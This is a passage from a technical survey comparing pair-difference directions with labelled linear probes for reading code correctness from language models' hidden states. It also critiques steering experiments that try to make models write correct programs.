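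The four-choice test would still have the confound even if the directions were fitted on better pairs. To remove it, a researcher could have a language model rewrite every reference solution, run the code to confirm that it still passes its tests, and then repeat the four-choice test with the directions already fitted. The same model should rewrite the incorrect programs too, so that rewriting doesn't become another clue. If accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 57 percent to about 25, most of the original result would have come from style or authorship. If it stayed near 57 percent, those explanations would be much less plausible.

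## How do pairs compare with labelled probes of single programs?

The pair method can rank several programs for the same task, but a labeled probe can be used to judge whether a single program works, which is what a developer with only one program needs to know. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) defines the task as classifying single programs as correct or incorrect. However, someone first has to run tests on the programs used to fit the probe, often thousands of them.

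### Why a pair direction gives no verdict

In the earlier model, a program's hidden state is the sum of the task's content $c_i$, a vector for correctness and a remainder. Its score on a direction is therefore also a sum:

$$s(h_i^{\pm}) = s(c_i) + s(a^{\pm}) + s(e_i^{\pm})$$

Comparing two programs for the same task cancels $s(c_i)$, but the score of a single program still contains it. Suppose correctness adds 2 to the score, while the content adds 10 for one task and 5 for another. The correct programs score 12 and 7, and the incorrect ones score 10 and 5. The direction ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the correct programs from the incorrect ones, because the incorrect program for the first task scores higher (10) than the correct program for the second (7).

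A labeled probe is trained on programs for many tasks, so it has to find a direction that works across them. But because some tasks are easier than others, it can also predict correctness from a task's difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks in 90 percent of attempts and the other half in 10 percent. A probe that detects only which tasks are easy is right about 90 percent of single programs and has an AUROC of 0.90. It also gives every attempt at a task the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between a correct and an incorrect program for that task.

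### Classifying finished programs

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, had five code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters write ten programs for each of 2,489 tasks. Preparing the data took about 86 hours on one GPU. Bui and colleagues then took about a minute to train a small neural network to predict the test results from the last token's hidden state in the last layer. By comparison, LAT needs test results for only 30 HumanEval tasks.

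Each model wrote both the correct and the incorrect programs in its dataset, so the classifier can't succeed by recognizing authorship. Differences in authorship could explain LAT's results on reference solutions.

The table compares the classifier's accuracy, in percent, with a baseline that always gives the more common answer. For the HumanEval test, Bui and colleagues trained the classifier on MBPP. DevEval contains 1,825 functions from existing software projects. Its baseline covers the whole benchmark, so the baseline for the test programs alone may differ by a few points.

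| Model | HumanEval, more common answer | HumanEval, classifier | DevEval, more common answer | DevEval, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 53 | 66 | 88 | 86 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 79 | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Code Llama 7B | 61 | 69 | 80 | 81 |
| Code Llama 13B | 59 | 64 | 84 | 81 |
| Magicoder 7B | 73 | 56 | 76 | 77 |

On HumanEval, the classifier did much worse than a constant answer for two of the five models. On DevEval, its accuracy was about the same as always answering "incorrect", but accuracy understates what it learned there. Its F1 score for Magicoder, averaged over both answers, was 0.73, while a constant answer would get about 0.65.

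The classifier did better on new tasks from a benchmark it had been trained on, with accuracies of up to 79 percent. For Code Llama 7B, it reached 75 percent on a test set in which about half of the programs were correct. For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, training on a fifth of the data gave 71 percent accuracy and training on three fifths gave 77 percent, and adding more data hardly helped.

Bui and colleagues attribute part of the drop between benchmarks to different prompt templates. In a preliminary test, training on mixed prompts raised accuracy from 68 to 72 percent. LAT is similarly sensitive to the prompt.

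Bui and colleagues also let the classifier choose among several attempts at the same task, so that differences in task difficulty couldn't help it. For three models in three settings, this raised the share of tasks solved by 1 to 6 percentage points. LAT was less consistent at ranking a model's own programs, although most of the models and tasks were different. Bui and colleagues' baseline for Code Llama 7B on HumanEval is puzzling, because they report that the model solves 60 percent of tasks without the classifier, but only 39 percent of its programs in their dataset are correct.

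A test across programming languages is less informative because the tasks in each language were versions of the same HumanEval problems. The classifier had an average F1 of 0.75 on languages left out of its training data, but it could have learned from the other languages which problems were hard.

### Predicting success before the program exists

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at a coding task would pass the tests. The probe used the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The experiment used 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with easy, medium and hard problems, and the probe's average AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.88.

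Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. To remove its influence, Di Cicco used linear regression to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached 0.84 on what remained. A linear effect of length therefore can't explain this result, but the probe could still rely on other signs of difficulty, such as the topic. Comparing the probe with a baseline that used only the benchmark's three difficulty levels would show how much the hidden state adds to them.

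This probe can't detect a bug, because the program hasn't been written yet. All attempts at a task share the same prompt, so the pair method, which subtracts one attempt's hidden state at this token from another's, gives exactly zero and removes everything this probe uses.

The classifier that Bui and colleagues trained may rely on the same information. They also tried reading the hidden states at the first and last tokens of the model's answer and at the first and last tokens of the code. In Magicoder's last layer, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.78 across these four positions. The hidden state at the start of the answer was therefore nearly as useful as the one at the end, where the model has processed the whole program.

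### Following an agent through its edits

Coding agents let researchers compare different versions of a program for the same task. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two models to fix or extend real software projects. The median attempt had 52 steps, in which the agent read files, edited code or ran tests. The researchers tested the program after each edit and fitted linear probes to predict the results from the agent's hidden states. They evaluated the probes on tasks not used to fit them.

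The best probes for predicting whether the current program passed all its tests had AUROCs of 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. Probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels scored 0.50. On a benchmark they hadn't been fitted on, probes for full or partial correctness scored 0.63 to 0.78, depending on the model and benchmark.

The shuffled labels show that the probes didn't succeed just by having enough weights to fit anything, but the probes could still have relied on simpler signals. Before the first edit, the program doesn't yet do what the task asks, so a probe can gain accuracy by detecting how far the agent has got. Agents also run tests and read the output, so the hidden state may just encode a test result already in the text.

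Silva and colleagues also fitted probes to predict the state of the program several steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, AUROC fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 over 25 steps on one benchmark and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on the other. After 50 steps it was still slightly above chance. They interpret this as evidence that the agent represents programs it hasn't written yet.

But the median attempt had only two edits, so the program often stays the same for many steps, and knowing its present state may be enough to predict its future one. Difficulty also helps with prediction, as Di Cicco's results show. Testing the probes only where the result later changes would be more informative. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the agent uses this information.

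### Finding the wrong line

Ranking the lines of one program removes the effect of task difficulty, much as pairing does. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, present PtTrust, which combines pairs with a labeled probe. It first trains a sparse autoencoder on hidden states at the end of each line. Some of the training data consists of original lines paired with lines altered by swapping or deleting code. For two lines $x_i$ and $x_j$ in a pair, the autoencoder's encoder $f$ has the additional loss

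$$\max\bigl(0,\; \epsilon - \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert\bigr)^2$$

The loss pushes the two representations at least $\epsilon$ apart. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the loss is 0.36 at a distance of 0.4 and zero at a distance of 1 or more. Swapping the two lines doesn't change the loss, so the encoder can't learn from it which line is wrong. That information comes from labels, as it does for the sign in PCA. Here the labels are on answers to 368 Python problems.

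When Code Llama 34B translated programs between Python and Java, the line PtTrust ranked as riskiest contained 22 percent of the erroneous tokens. The line a plain probe ranked as riskiest contained 14 percent, and the line with the lowest average token probability contained 4 percent. PtTrust beat the plain probe in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of task, and beat the token-probability baseline in eight.

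These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the pairs, because PtTrust also has the autoencoder and much more training data. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o marked most of the erroneous lines, and its repairs failed for 44 to 53 percent of the incorrect programs on the translation tasks.

PtTrust was weak at classifying whole programs as correct or incorrect. It was more accurate than a constant answer in only three of the six combinations for which Huang and colleagues give the number of incorrect programs. Its hidden states seem more useful for comparing lines than for judging whole programs.

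### Information the model can't yet use

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model's remaining layers can't turn into an answer. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured this gap with short Python programs whose output is a single digit. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the digit. They also copied the hidden state into a second run of the model, whose prompt asked for the output but left out the code. The remaining layers then finished the computation.

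In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before both methods gave it, a gap of about 38 percent of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap was between 24 and 42 percent of model depth.

Sometimes the model reached a usable answer and then lost it. Copying the earlier hidden state into a later layer restored the right output in 47.8 percent of these cases. In other cases the answer was readable but never became usable, and copying the first readable state into the last few layers recovered it 22 to 38 percent of the time. These experiments are good evidence that the hidden states affect the output, but they don't provide a way to repair answers, because choosing which state to copy required knowing the right digit.

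Chen and colleagues also compared programs with a loop with equivalent programs that had the loop written out line by line. Copying part of the computation in two late layers from the loop version corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers for the written-out version, while copying it from an unrelated program corrected none.

These results may explain why LAT could identify the right program when asking the same model didn't. The information may be readable in the model's representations without being available to the layers that produce the verdict. This remains a hypothesis, because working out a program's output is a different problem from judging whether the program solves a task.

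### Does steering make programs correct?

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to change whether Gemma-2-2b wrote correct programs. They used labeled results on MBPP to select autoencoder features from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Adding one feature's direction fixed 4.04 percent of the incorrect programs but broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones.

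The paper's best feature for detecting errors had an F1 of 0.82, but flagging every program as wrong would do about as well. Assuming the paper's features did no worse than chance, the reported precision and recall imply that about 64 to 70 percent of the programs were wrong, which would give that baseline an F1 of 0.78 to 0.83. The best feature's AUROC was only about 0.6.

For the same shares, steering 1,000 programs would fix about 26 to 28 and break about 44 to 53. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only the programs that the error feature flags. But by the same calculation, the feature would also flag at least 70 percent of the correct programs, so most of them would still be steered.

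Removing the steering feature's direction from the model broke 83.6 percent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 percent for an unrelated feature. The broken programs were often empty or contained only comments. This suggests that the model needs the direction to write code, but doesn't show that the direction represents correctness.

In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) report better results for code that describes computer chips. They steer attention heads, the parts of a layer that collect information from other tokens. To select heads, they measure how much each head's attention differs between a correct and an incorrect program, then subtract how much it differs between two correct programs written in different ways. The subtraction controls for style, which ordinary correct–incorrect pairs don't do. For example, a head with differences of 0.3 and 0.05 scores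 0.25, so the method prefers it to a head with differences of 0.5 and 0.4, which scores 0.1.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt on VerilogEval. The comparison method, inference-time intervention (ITI), selects attention heads with labeled probes and steers them along the difference of means.

| Model | No steering | ITI | CASS-RTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 18.2 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
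| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 37.1 | 44.8 | 48.7 |

On a harder benchmark, CVDP, CASS-RTL raised the share of correct programs from 3.8 to 5.1 percent for Code Llama and from 10.2 to 16.6 percent for Qwen. The percentages fit a test of 78 tasks, which would make Code Llama's gain a single task. These gains are net, so they don't show how many tasks the models got right without steering but wrong with it.

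Akyash and colleagues describe their method as needing no labels, but it sorts programs by correctness, which requires labels. It then subtracts each group's average representation before applying PCA, which removes the average difference between correct and incorrect programs. The resulting directions describe variation within the groups and may miss correctness. PCA on pairs can miss a distinction for the same reason when the two examples in every pair are in the same order. Steering toward the average representation of incorrect programs would test whether the method's gains depend on correctness.

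Steering has also had side effects in work on secure code. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) describes a method that uses separate directions for safety and correctness, and lists adverse effects of steering as an open problem.

### A comparison on the same programs

None of these studies compares a pair direction with a labeled probe at detecting correct programs in the same dataset. Comparing CASS-RTL with ITI comes close, but the two methods differ in how they steer as well as in how they select heads, and neither involves evaluating a finished program. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) compares the two kinds of direction more directly. The average difference between secure and vulnerable programs for the same prompt steered better than a labeled probe's direction for every type of vulnerability tested. But this result is about steering toward security,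 and a direction that is good for steering can be poor for detection.

In AxBench, a difference of means detected general concepts in text about as well as a labeled probe did. We can't assume the same for programs, because much of a probe's accuracy may come from recognizing easy tasks. The probes' AUROCs are therefore weaker evidence for the pair method than they appear. The result from Bui and colleagues is more relevant because they chose among attempts at the same task, but the improvement was small.

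Their published dataset contains most of the data needed for a fair comparison, including hidden states and test results for ten attempts at each task. A researcher could pair correct and incorrect attempts at the same task, fit a pair direction and a labeled probe to the same programs, and test both on new tasks. Comparing programs within each task would show which method better detects correctness. Comparing programs across tasks, with a probe of the prompt alone as a baseline, would show how much the predictions depend on the program rather than the prompt. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues could run the same test on the programs their models wrote for the ranking experiment.
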